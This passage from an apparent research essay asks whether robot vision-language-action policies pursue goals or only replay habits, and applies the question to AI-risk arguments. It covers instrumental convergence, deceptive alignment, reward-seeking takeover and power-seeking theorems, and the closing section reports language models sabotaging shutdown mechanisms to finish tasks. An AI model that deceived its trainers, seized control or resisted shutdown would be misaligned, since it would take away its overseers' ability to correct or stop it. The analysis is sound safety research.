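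For the main test, Li designed 20 tasks in which the arm had learned to reach both the place to grasp an object and the place to release it, but had never seen the two combined. Interpolation raised π0's success rate from 9% to 83%, so π0 must be able to connect familiar movements along paths that no demonstration contained, and its failures without interpolation were not mainly due to a lack of skill.

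Much of the improvement is possible without editing activations. When Li gave π0 the first task's instruction and switched to the second's halfway through, it succeeded 69% of the time. Both methods need a person to choose two suitable tasks and decide when to switch between them. Li had to switch earlier for a task in which the bottle stood close to the bowl. The wording of the new instruction also matters, since interpolation with a blank instruction succeeded only 25% of the time. Even with switched instructions, some policies often failed to join the two halves. π0-FAST succeeded 35% of the time, and OpenVLA-OFT never did.

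### What the recombined parts are

Li's other experiments show that the behaviors π0 combines are mostly movements to particular places. In one scene, orange juice stood where the wine bottle had been during training, and the bottle stood where the cream cheese had been. To get the juice onto the stove, Li used the text latent and the wording of "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet". The arm picked up the juice, even though the bottle was within reach. Four tasks of this kind succeeded 85% of the time on average.

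In the Object suite, the target is always either at the centre of the scene or at the top right. Four policies, including π0, gave the same result there. Li used "pick up the cream cheese" for every target at the centre and "pick up the alphabet soup" for every target at the top right, and the policies succeeded in 86% to 99% of runs. When Li moved the target anywhere else, all four scored 0%, and the gripper took whatever was in the target's old place.

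So when interpolation puts the cream cheese on the cabinet, the arm goes to where cream cheese used to stand, closes its gripper and carries whatever it holds to another familiar place. The result is new, but π0 would probably have put a different object on the cabinet if one had stood in the cream cheese's place.

Li's results and the edits at the word "apple" are compatible, because an edit can only trigger what the policy already associates with a name. After training on LIBERO, π0 responds to an object's name by going to a place, while the policy with randomly placed objects went to the object itself.

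### Why choosing an object is not yet having an end

None of these studies gave a robot a new goal. Li came closest, since no training task had the goal of putting cream cheese on the cabinet, but the experimenter supplied the sequence that led to that result.

The trials with randomly placed objects support the claim that the network represents the task. Something in the network stands for the object to fetch, and changing it changes which object the arm fetches, wherever the object is. This is part of what a portable goal requires. But the policy may still lack the goal of getting the banana into the basket. A habit of approaching whatever object the word activations specify, gripping it and carrying it to a basket would produce the same 56 successes. The edit would redirect that habit by changing its input, as it would any procedure that takes an object's name as input.

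An arm's behaviour after a failure is more informative. An arm that pursues an outcome should try again when its gripper closes on nothing, and π0.5 often does. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* investigates where this behaviour comes from, using a feature in π0.5 that is active during recovery from failed grasps. The researchers used the feature to find such recoveries in the training data, then trained a version of the policy that did not learn from those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training tokens. When they closed the gripper by hand before the arm had grasped anything, this version took about 13 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with about 3 seconds for the unmodified policy and about 4 for a version that had skipped random moments instead. Without this disturbance, the version trained without recoveries completed its task in all 20 trials.

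π0.5 therefore seems to have learned to try again largely from demonstrations of people trying again. If the policy had inferred from the scene that it did not yet have the object, it should have reopened the gripper almost as quickly without those examples. It probably did not lack the skill to reopen the gripper, because the arm has to open it in every ordinary run to release the object. The experiment covers only one policy and one kind of disturbance, and a policy that learns from rewards might be more likely to connect a failed grasp with the outcome it prevents.

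The edit that selects an object could be used to test whether a policy has a goal. Suppose a policy has learned to take lids off pots in one task and to put fruit in a basket in another. The experimenter uses the edit to select the banana, then puts a lid on the basket. If the policy now has the goal of getting the banana into the basket, it should take the lid off first, although neither the instruction nor the edit refers to a lid. Li's results give little reason to expect this from π0, which usually failed to combine two movements it knew even when the instruction asked for both.

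## Does broader training or a language-model planner supply the missing goal?

A roboticist could object that most of this evidence comes from poorly trained robots. LIBERO supplies about 50 demonstrations per task, and the objects barely move between them. In CoinRun, adding a few training levels with randomly placed coins greatly reduced the problem, so richer training might do the same for robot arms. Another proposal leaves the arm's policy unchanged and uses a language model to direct it.

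### Ten times more demonstrations

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained two policies on up to 100,000 demonstrations of a single skill. A simulated arm had an apple, an orange, a mug, a Rubik's cube and a marker pen in front of it, and had to grasp the one the instruction named. In the easiest version, each object stayed within a small region of its own, much as in LIBERO. In the hardest version, every object could be anywhere on the tabletop. The table shows SmolVLA's results over 100 trials per row.

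| Region for each object | Grasped the requested object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole table (35 × 50 cm) | 2% | 12% | 4% |

In the hardest version, increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

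Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies learn to grasp but not to connect the instruction with an object. Another of their experiments supports this for SmolVLA. During training, each object appeared in only three of five small regions. When the researchers put an object in one of the other two, success fell from 44% to 0%, and the arm ended near the requested object in 2% of trials instead of 100%. SmolVLA had apparently learned to associate each object's name with the regions where the object had appeared.

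The hardest version is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion. SmolVLA succeeded only 15% of the time even with one object on the table, when it had nothing to choose between. The extra data may also have had little chance to help, because training at the default settings covered less than one pass through the full dataset. The 100,000 demonstrations have 50 time steps each, or 5 million in total, while training used 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or 3.84 million. For π0.5, training also changed only the action expert, although the choice of task seems to pass through the vision-language part.

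The third row suggests that SmolVLA does use an object's current position when the object is near a familiar place. An arm that always went to the middle of a 12 × 16 cm region would end within 5 cm of a randomly placed object about 41% of the time, since $\pi\cdot5^2/(12\cdot16)\approx0.41$. SmolVLA ended that close in every trial. Like π0-FAST's results, this is consistent with a habit that uses visual feedback.

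### More varied data and a larger model

A policy may learn less from a hundred thousand similar demonstrations than from a smaller but more varied set. π0.7 learns from many kinds of robots, videos of people and failed attempts. Its training prompts label episodes with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, so the policy can learn from a clumsy episode without copying the clumsiness when someone asks for high quality.

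Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 folded a T-shirt with a robot that had never trained on laundry, performing as well as expert human operators did on their first attempts. A stored list of joint commands for one robot would not fold a shirt with another, so something more general must have carried over, but it could be a flexible skill rather than a goal. A person coached the robot step by step to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The researchers can use such coaching to train a version of the model that generates the steps itself.

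Higher benchmark scores are weak evidence that broader training gives a policy a goal. *RotVLA* (2026) describes a policy that did 3% better on LIBERO after pretraining on 40% of the available robot data, and better still with all of it. But better-learned habits would also raise the score on LIBERO's familiar scenes.

In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the size of the vision-language model underneath the policy from 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. On altered LIBERO-PRO scenes, the largest model succeeded 45.1% of the time, while none of the smaller ones exceeded 31.3%. On LIBERO's Goal suite, the largest model did as well with 10 demonstrations per task as a 2-billion-parameter model did with 50.

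Size may not be the reason, since one 32-billion-parameter model scored 22.8% on the altered scenes, below a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family (29.3%), and the 552-billion-parameter model comes from a different developer. The tests also changed the objects and their surroundings, while the best evidence for habits came from swapping objects or requesting a different one. A better model of the visual world could help a policy recognise a familiar situation under new lighting or with a new tablecloth, which would make its habits more robust without giving it a goal.

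### What fine-tuning takes away

Broad training may also give a policy abilities that it loses when engineers fine-tune it for a particular task. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations of one task at a time, always with the same request. The resulting policies showed what they call lock-in. One that had learned to put bread on a plate tended to take the bread when asked for an apple, and one that had learned to pick up the right-hand cup kept going right when told to take the left one.

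Their remedy, DeLock, has two parts. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the part of the network that processes images close to its original weights. When the robot runs, the program computes the movement direction twice, once for the new request and once for the old one, and exaggerates the difference:

$$v=v_{\text{old}}+w\,(v_{\text{new}}-v_{\text{old}}).$$

Suppose positive numbers mean rightward movement. The old request, for the right cup, gives 1.0. The new request, for the left cup, gives 0.8, so the arm would still go right. With $w=10$, the result is $1.0-2.0=-1.0$, and the arm goes left.

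The table shows the number of successes in 20 trials with a physical arm. The second column gives results for a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations from many settings, instead of the small sets.

| New request | Trained on DROID | DeLock | Penalty only | Exaggeration only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack green on blue, not blue on green | 18 | 19 | 18 | 7 |
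| Apple or carrot, not bread | 18 | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Left cup, not right cup | 11 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Door with an apple label, not a banana label | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

The objection is therefore partly right. With broad data, π0.5 usually handled the object named in the request, and the penalty alone preserved most of this ability without any new demonstrations. But broad data did not help much with "left" and "right". The arm succeeded 11 times out of 20, about what it would get by picking a cup at random, and Huang and colleagues report that it seemed to switch between the two cups unpredictably. For the left cup, the fine-tuned network evidently still distinguished the two requests, since exaggerating the difference was enough to change the outcome. However, DeLock requires someone to specify which request the policy is stuck on.

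A policy can also go to the right object and then do the wrong thing with it. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, taught policies two skills, each with a different object. For example, the arm learned to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres, from 16 demonstrations of each. When told to rotate the banana, π0.5 usually went to the banana and moved it back. Each trial earned one point for the right object, one for the right skill and one for completing the task. π0.5 scored 38.2% on tasks with the skills swapped, barely more than the 33.3% it would have scored by always choosing the right object and the wrong skill. The researchers had frozen its vision-language part, so preserving the knowledge in that part did not prevent the problem.

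Their own policy, w²VLA, receives the object's location and the skill to perform as separate inputs. It compares the object's name with each patch of the image to produce a map of where the object probably is. A separate input encodes the name of the skill. Training also hides the detailed image features half the time, so that the policy can't rely on a banana's appearance to decide what to do. This policy scored 91.7% on the exchanged tasks. In one set of tasks, its score fell from 94.4% to 58.3% without the hiding, and to 55.6% when the network received the skill before the location.

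Separating the two inputs lets the policy apply a skill to different objects, which is an improvement over a habit triggered by seeing the object. However, "rotate by 90 degrees" specifies a movement, and the policy need not represent the movement's intended result. The location it uses also depends on the camera's view. In a simulated test, changing the camera's position cut the success rate from 88.6% to 9.8%.

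### A planner that gives the orders

In many recent robots, a second model decides what to do next. This planner, a vision-language model, receives the overall task and issues short commands, such as "pick up the banana", which a VLA carries out. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop that covers most of these systems.

1. The planner receives the task $I$, the current images and sometimes a record of earlier steps.
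2. It writes a command $l$.
3. The VLA acts on $l$ until a timer runs out or a success detector judges that the command is complete.
4. The planner looks at the new scene and writes the next command.

Leaving out the record of earlier steps, the probability of an action $a$ given the observation $o$ is

$$\pi(a\mid o,I)=\sum_l \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a\mid o,l)\;\pi_{\text{planner}}(l\mid o,I).$$

The overall task $I$ appears only in the planner's term, so the VLA receives "pick up the banana" whether the purpose is to clear the table or to make a smoothie.

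Hu and colleagues compared a VLA alone with two versions of this system. Some simulated tasks were short, some were long, and some had indirect instructions, such as putting "the object you pour coffee in" on a plate. A physical robot had to sort fruit onto plates of matching colours.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Fruit placed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA alone | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
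| Simple planner | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best planner | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The simple planner made no difference on short tasks, which mostly test movement, but it helped with tasks that require choosing and ordering. The best version's simulated results somewhat overstate its performance, because the simulator provided information about which objects were touching that the physical robot did not have. Letting the planner reason before answering consistently improved results, but using a larger planner did not.

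The VLA mattered more. On a separate set of LIBERO tasks, fine-tuning π0.5 on a single instruction cut the whole system's success rate from 73.3% to 32.0%. Lock-in therefore also hurts the performance of a robot with a planner, because the planner's commands stop having any effect.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses this division of labour with a success detector, and Helix, from the company Figure, uses it with a fixed timer. In π0.7, a policy with the same architecture as the main model writes the commands, and a third model draws the pictures of the desired scene. Some researchers have recently let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robots, directly or together with learned policies. Yu and colleagues note that Astra's repeated reasoning makes each decision slow and costly.

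### Does a language model pursue the goal it is given?

The planner can supply the missing goal only if it has a goal itself, not just an instruction in its input. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined this in GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. The model received a maze as text and had to reach a goal square, moving one square at a time.

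Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect how well the language model played. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 trials. This resembles the test with a button and a door proposed for the maze mouse. But the mouse would have had to learn separately what the button does, while the language model was given an explanation of the key and the door in its prompt.

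The language model did less well at ignoring a key it didn't need. In mazes with a key but no door, it picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wasted moves took it toward the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of trials.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because so many games reward collecting them. That would be a habit from training competing with the goal in the prompt, as with the mouse that collected more keys than it could use. Any such habit was weak, since the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of the mazes with a key and no door. The model might also have fetched the key because it wrongly predicted a door.

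Arghal and colleagues studied how the model represented the maze by training probes to reconstruct it from the model's activations. The probes usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but often missed walls. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the reconstructed one. They take this as a sign that many errors come from an inaccurate representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But some of these matches must be coincidences, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one.

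Other probes tested for plans. Before the model reasoned in writing, a probe could predict its next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% by guessing. After the model had reasoned, its next move became easier to predict (66.5%, up from 41.5%), but longer sequences became harder.

The evidence that these representations control the model's moves is much weaker than for the Sokoban network. Editing single layers at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers injected activations from a maze with the agent or the goal elsewhere into every layer at once, and only at the maze text or just before the answer. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze text is close to giving the model a different maze.

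The behaviour is still good evidence of a portable goal, at least in small mazes. The model reached the goal in new layouts and took an unfamiliar route when the direct one was closed. Planners for current robots are usually much more capable than GPT-OSS-20B, but the results from these mazes don't show whether they are also less easily distracted.

### What the repertoire limits

If a planner has portable goals and the VLA has only motor programs, the two together can pass tests that the VLA fails alone. In the test with a lid on the fruit basket, for example, a planner that detects the lid can issue "take the lid off" and then "put the banana in the basket", and each command can trigger one of the VLA's motor programs. If someone adds that the banana is rotten, the planner can drop the second command.

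This happened with Hu and colleagues' fruit-sorting robot, which put a fruit in the wrong place and then corrected the mistake by following the planner's next commands. π0.5 needed demonstrations of how to recover when its gripper closed on nothing, but the fruit robot needed no demonstration of its recovery because ordinary commands to pick up and place a fruit were enough.

By the behavioural tests, then, such a system is goal-directed as a whole, and its goal is in the planner's part of the loop. This depends on the planner seeing what happens. Tsagkas and colleagues show Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turning a request to clean up a table into eight commands for w²VLA. If a robot ran through such a list without the planner looking again, it would be following a plan made for a purpose, but it would go on to the next command even after dropping the first banana.

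The repertoire of the vision-language-action model (VLA) limits what the planner can achieve. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, describe a robot that picked up a mushroom instead of a hammer. The planner detected the error and instructed the arm to drop the mushroom and reach for the hammer, but the arm reached for the mushroom again. The planner had identified the hammer as further to the right, but the VLA could not follow commands about directions.

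Retrying helps only if the failures are random. If a command works half the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.5^4\approx94\%$. If the arm always goes to where the object used to be, every attempt fails.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues reduced this problem by using other models to describe existing robot recordings in more ways, turning about 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. These included movements ("move left"), points in the image ("grasp the object at" certain coordinates) and paths for the gripper. If the planner gave an object's location in the image, a VLA trained on these commands could pick it up even when it could not identify the object by name. When a command failed, the planner could try another kind, such as "move right and up to the hammer handle".

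In some trials, a person took the planner's place, with at least two seconds between commands. The robot then completed nearly 100% of the tasks, which included unfamiliar objects and movements. The person plainly had the goal in those trials, and the VLA's lack of one hardly mattered. The same person did considerably worse when they could choose only from ordinary task descriptions.

The time between commands also limits the planner. Hu and colleagues recommend running the VLA for 4 to 8 seconds before calling the planner again, since more frequent checks use more computation and improve results only slightly. If a glass starts to tip during those seconds, the planner can't intervene, and only the VLA's habits can keep the glass from falling.

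A small repertoire restricts the planner's choice of ends much less. The table-clearing example uses seven skills and six objects, which makes 42 possible commands and about 10 trillion sequences of eight. Most are useless, but the useful ones include some that produce results no demonstration contained. A planner could use the same commands that clear a table to hide someone's keys under a bowl, and the VLA would carry them out in the same way. Testing the VLA alone can therefore show which movements a robot can make, but not what a planner will use them for.

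## Which arguments for AI danger depend on goals?

The best-known arguments that AI is dangerous depend more on what a system is trying to achieve than on which movements it can make. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* points out that these arguments are predictions about generalisation, namely that a system that behaves well in training will behave badly later. In these arguments, the system's goal usually explains both the good behaviour and the bad.

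### Four arguments, premise by premise

In the lists below, "(goal)" marks each premise that requires the system to pursue an end.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals call for the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made it prominent.

1. The system pursues some end. (goal)
2. For most ends, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps others from changing its end.
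3. The system recognises this and chooses actions by how much they help its end. (goal)
4. Nothing else that it values, such as following instructions, outweighs the advantage.
5. It therefore tries to stay on and gain resources, whether or not anyone wants it to.

The second premise has exceptions. A robot that only wants to hand over a glass of water as soon as possible gains nothing by stockpiling water first. *Two Tales* emphasizes the fourth premise more. Someone who likes money has some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, but won't if robbing it conflicts with other things they value. The usual defences of instrumental convergence show only that power would be useful to a system, not that the system will seek it.

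Goal misgeneralization becomes an argument for danger as follows.

1. In training, several ends would lead to the same rewarded behaviour.
2. The system learns an end that its designers did not intend. (goal)
3. In a new situation, the intended and the learned end call for different actions, and the system keeps its abilities.
4. It uses those abilities to bring about the unintended end. (goal)

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, we can read both marked premises as descriptions of behaviour, so the CoinRun character qualifies even if it only has a habit of running right. On that reading, we can still use the argument to predict accidents, some of them serious. To predict that the system will work around people who try to stop it, we also need instrumental convergence, which requires the system to be pursuing an end.

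Deceptive alignment means that a system behaves well only to achieve some other, long-term goal. *Two Tales* summarises the case made by the researcher Evan Hubinger.

1. In training, the system picks up rough aims and rules of thumb that happen to work.
2. It learns that it is in training and how training changes it.
3. Its rough aims harden into a stable goal that concerns the world after training and differs from what the designers wanted. (goal)
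4. It behaves well because this protects its chances of achieving the goal later. (goal)
5. When it no longer needs to behave well, it stops. (goal)

Reward maximization comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who imagines a company that trains a capable model called Alex on ratings from people.

1. Training reinforces whatever earns high ratings.
2. The raters make predictable mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes pays.
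3. Alex understands this and learns to choose actions by the reward they will bring. (goal)
4. Alex still wants reward after training ends. (goal)
5. Taking control away from people would secure more reward than serving them, so Alex tries to take control. (goal)

### Must a capable system have a goal?

Some writers have tried to derive the missing goal from rationality alone, with what they call coherence arguments. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a little for each swap. A trader can keep offering these swaps and collect money every time. People avoid such losses if they give every outcome a consistent number, its utility, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. These writers argue that a highly intelligent system would not accept avoidable losses, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue a goal.

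Rohin Shah, the lead author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, rejects the last step. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts his reasoning in two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove. If a system follows the policy $\pi$, give each action $a$ after each history $h$ the utility

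$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes } a \text{ after } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The system then gets the highest possible utility at every step by doing whatever it does. By this standard, the arm that put the soup on the floor maximised utility perfectly. The theorems describe how someone should weigh the preferences they already have, but don't restrict what those preferences are about. For example, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but has made no mistake if they wanted to see Paris.

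We therefore need something other than a theorem to show that a system cares about outcomes. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2019) expects that economic pressure will probably lead people to build goal-directed systems, because such systems are efficient. But economic pressure, unlike a theorem, doesn't rule out other designs. One of his examples is a set of services that each work for only an hour at a time. A planner produces a long-term plan, and a second program carries out the next step and leaves instructions for the steps after it. A commenter on the essay warns that such designs have to compete with goal-directed systems and may end up resembling them. Shah answers that a risk of catastrophe itself makes a system less efficient, though he admits that developers may underestimate the risk or race each other anyway.

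In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while the practical question is what is likely. She imagines two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and one with a couple who can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a system's behaviour may fit some invented utility function while its actual preferences conflict, and the conflict gives it a reason to change.

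In another of her examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays \$6 instead of \$5, for fewer hours and for classes they can't attend. If the program actually wants its user to have both a good membership and more money, it is failing by its own standards, even though one could invent a utility function that favours exactly this sequence.

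Grace describes three ways in which such failures could produce change. The system may correct itself, its makers or its training may correct it, or more consistent systems may outcompete it. She expects the resulting system to resemble the original, with less internal conflict. A creature whose valuation of a red ball varies between ten and fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated wish, such as riding a dolphin. It then wastes less effort working against itself, so it pushes the world in one direction more effectively.

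π0.5 has a conflict of this kind, between the pathway that draws the arm toward the named object and the one that draws it toward the object's old place. Training left the conflict unresolved, and Zhang and colleagues reduced it only because they wanted the arm to reach the object. This fits the second of Grace's routes, and all the pressure came from the researchers' goal. The arm had no means of noticing the conflict or caring about it.

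Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also grants that coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences. Her argument explains how weak goals could become stronger, but it doesn't refute Shah's main point that intelligence alone doesn't provide those weak goals.

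*There are no coherence theorems* disputes an earlier step. It argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to choose strategies worse than an available alternative if they can't be represented as maximising expected utility. If this is right, the pressure toward full expected-utility maximisation has no mathematical proof behind it, though the assistant program would still have a reason to stop wasting a dollar a week.

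### What the two takeover stories assume

*Two Tales* grants that future systems will have goals in a modest sense, because people want systems that stick to a task and get around obstacles. It argues that deceptive alignment and reward maximization require something more, which it calls Consequentialist Planning. This combines two assumptions about what training produces by default. The first is that the system's preferences about outcomes stay the same across contexts and concern what happens after an episode (one training run of a task) ends. The second is that the system plans, meaning that it represents those outcomes and chooses actions mainly by how likely they are to bring them about.

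Suppose an assistant gets a user to a meeting next Thursday and, in another session, investigates a scientific question. Each outcome lies beyond the session, and the assistant may plan carefully for both, but they have nothing in common except that somebody asked for them. The essay says that many arguments for dangerous goals establish only the first of these statements, while the takeover stories need the second:

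$$\forall e\;\exists O:\ \text{the system pursues } O \text{ in episode } e$$

$$\exists O\;\forall e:\ \text{the system pursues } O \text{ in episode } e$$

Hubinger gives two reasons to expect a lasting, misaligned goal. First, neural networks tend to learn simple patterns, and "get more diamonds" seems simpler than "get more diamonds, but only in this task and only until it ends". Second, almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to behave well in training, but very few goals match what people want, so most systems that behave well would be deceptive.

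The essay casts doubt on both. Many ordinary goals, such as baking bread or winning a particular chess match, have built-in limits. A deceptive system also needs more machinery than an obedient one. Either system must work out what the current task requires, but the deceptive one must also store its lasting goal, derive its good behaviour from that goal and watch for a chance to take over. None of these extra steps improves its performance in training, so training should tend to remove them.

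The author answers the counting argument with a parody borrowed from the researcher Quintin Pope. An image generator could secretly draw a llama in its early layers, erase it and then draw the requested picture. It could draw countless different llamas and has only one way to draw none, yet nobody expects it to draw a llama secretly. Counting possible hidden goals is informative only if we already have a reason to expect a hidden goal.

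The argument that a system will seize power to maximize reward faces a different difficulty, because reward adjusts the network during training and may not exist afterwards. To seek power for the sake of reward after that, the system would have to extend the concept to something that still exists, such as a number stored in a particular data centre. The author thinks a system is more likely to please its raters in situations that resemble training and otherwise fall back on behaviour that used to earn reward.

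The context-bound robots closely fit that alternative. When the scene changes, π0.5's arm also falls back on what worked in training. But Brown and Young's maze networks are some evidence for lasting preferences, because their preference for features of the first object persisted after the training that produced it, though the networks may not have done any planning.

In the best replies, commenters argue that the obedient system itself has the lasting preference. One says that a truly harmless assistant cares, in every context and beyond every episode, that people come to no harm. The author answers that harmlessness might work as a filter, which removes harmful options before the assistant chooses among the rest. The commenter sees no important difference between removing an option and preferring that its result not happen. This seems right as a point about the word "preference". But a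 filter on a system's own actions only gives it reasons to refrain from something, not a reason to gain power in order to prevent harm elsewhere, so it is not the kind of preference that the takeover stories depend on.

The essay reconstructs another reply from remarks by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this view, something in the system must select good outputs across all contexts, and effective thinking consists of searching for results that score well. Training then shapes what scores well, and a small error could be fatal. The author accepts that there must be a standard for selecting outputs, but suggests that it could be "do the requested task in an acceptable way", with the request specifying the outcome.

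This possibility is coherent, but no one has shown that training reliably produces it. Developers increasingly reward models for results on long, difficult tasks, which might favour a general drive to get results over a willingness to adopt the aim of each request. The essay considers a similar suggestion, that training on ambitious tasks gives models ambitious motives, but objects that this doesn't explain how those motives become stable. The essay's doubts weaken the claim that scheming is the default outcome more than the claim that it could happen.

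### Counting the settings that favour staying on

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical version of the claim that staying switched on is useful for most goals. It extends a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) that covered only policies that collect as much reward as possible.

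Suppose a household robot can end the day in one of four states: switched off, or switched on after washing the dishes, folding the laundry or sweeping the floor. A setting gives each state a value, and the robot brings about the state with the highest value. The first row of the table shows a setting in which being off has the highest value. Each of the other rows swaps the value of being off with the value of another state.

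| Setting | Off | Dishes | Laundry | Floor | Robot ends the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 | off |
| Off and dishes exchanged | 6 | 10 | 3 | 0 | on |
| Off and laundry exchanged | 3 | 6 | 10 | 0 | on |
| Off and floor exchanged | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 | on |

Every setting that favours being off leads in this way to three that favour staying on. The four values can be arranged in 24 ways. Being off has the highest value in 6 of them and another state does in the other 18, so three quarters favour staying on.

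In the general theorem, $A$ and $B$ are two sets of outcomes, here "off" and "on". The setting is $\theta$, and $p(B\mid\theta)$ is the probability that the decision procedure picks an outcome in $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if $n$ different rearrangements turn every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$, and different rearrangements never produce the same setting. Then, among all rearrangements $\theta'$ of any setting,

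$$\bigl|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')>p(A\mid\theta')\}\bigr|\;\ge\; n\,\bigl|\{\theta' : p(B\mid\theta')<p(A\mid\theta')\}\bigr| .$$

For the household robot, $n=3$ and the inequality is $18\ge 3\times 6$. Turner and Tadepalli call this a tendency to seek power, because the robot can reach many outcomes while it is on and none once it is off.

The share of settings is a probability only if every rearrangement is equally likely, and developers don't choose rewards at random. They rarely want a robot that does nothing, so the share of rewards used in practice that favour staying on may be higher than three quarters. They can also reward a robot for letting people switch it off, which none of the four states describes.

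The theorem doesn't require the robot to have a goal. Turner and Tadepalli show that a procedure that ignores the setting and picks an outcome at random also meets the condition. A household robot like this would end the day switched on three times out of four, but it wouldn't respond to a person reaching for its switch. To predict resistance, we have to add that the robot represents a goal and looks for ways around whatever threatens it. Turner and Tadepalli openly present this addition as speculation, suggesting that advanced training may produce internal goals and that different rewards would produce different ones.

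### Can a fixed repertoire be retargeted?

Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes a reward setting and produces a policy. Power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. They also describe a "stubborn" procedure that fails the retargetability condition because it chooses the same thing whatever the setting.

A finished robot policy is somewhere in between. Its weights are fixed, but it still takes an instruction, which we can treat as the setting. Changing the instruction changes what π0.5 does in LIBERO's Goal suite, so the policy is retargetable among the tasks it has learned. But none of those tasks affects whether the arm stays on. Someone else decides that, and no instruction leads the arm to interfere. Since the arm has no choice between staying on and being turned off, the theorem does not apply to its tendency to stay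 on.

The paper gives a similar example from Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which a character explores a temple full of traps. An older learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could make its character go elsewhere. A better algorithm that can explore nearby rooms may stay for a key if keys earn more than swords, and leave for a sword if swords earn more. For this reason, Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable.

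It also matters what the settings assign value to. At the start of the game, the character has five possible moves, and Turner and Tadepalli suppose that all except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If the settings assign values to the moves themselves, four out of five settings favour a fatal move. If they instead assign values to where the character ends up much later, most favour climbing down, because a living character can reach far more places. So if a policy's instruction only selects a stored movement, the policy is retargetable only over movements, and that kind of retargetability doesn't imply a tendency to survive.

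The training process behind a robot arm is far more flexible than the finished arm, since engineers can demonstrate almost any movement, including how to block a switch. But an imitation policy trained on other movements wouldn't discover how to block the switch because doing so was useful. A planner could, if some of the commands it can send to the arm happen to block the switch, so a robot with a planner may meet the condition even though its arm doesn't.

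### A fresh goal in every context

*Two Tales* argues that the takeover stories need one lasting goal, but a system without one might still be dangerous. Suppose a planner receives a new task each morning and remembers nothing from the day before. On Monday it has to clear tables, and on Tuesday it has to deliver medicine. Each day it can work out afresh that it won't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to adopt the same subgoal of preventing shutdown, even though its task has changed.

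Language models have already shown something like this. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, in which several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attributes its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. Neither explanation requires a goal that lasts beyond the task.

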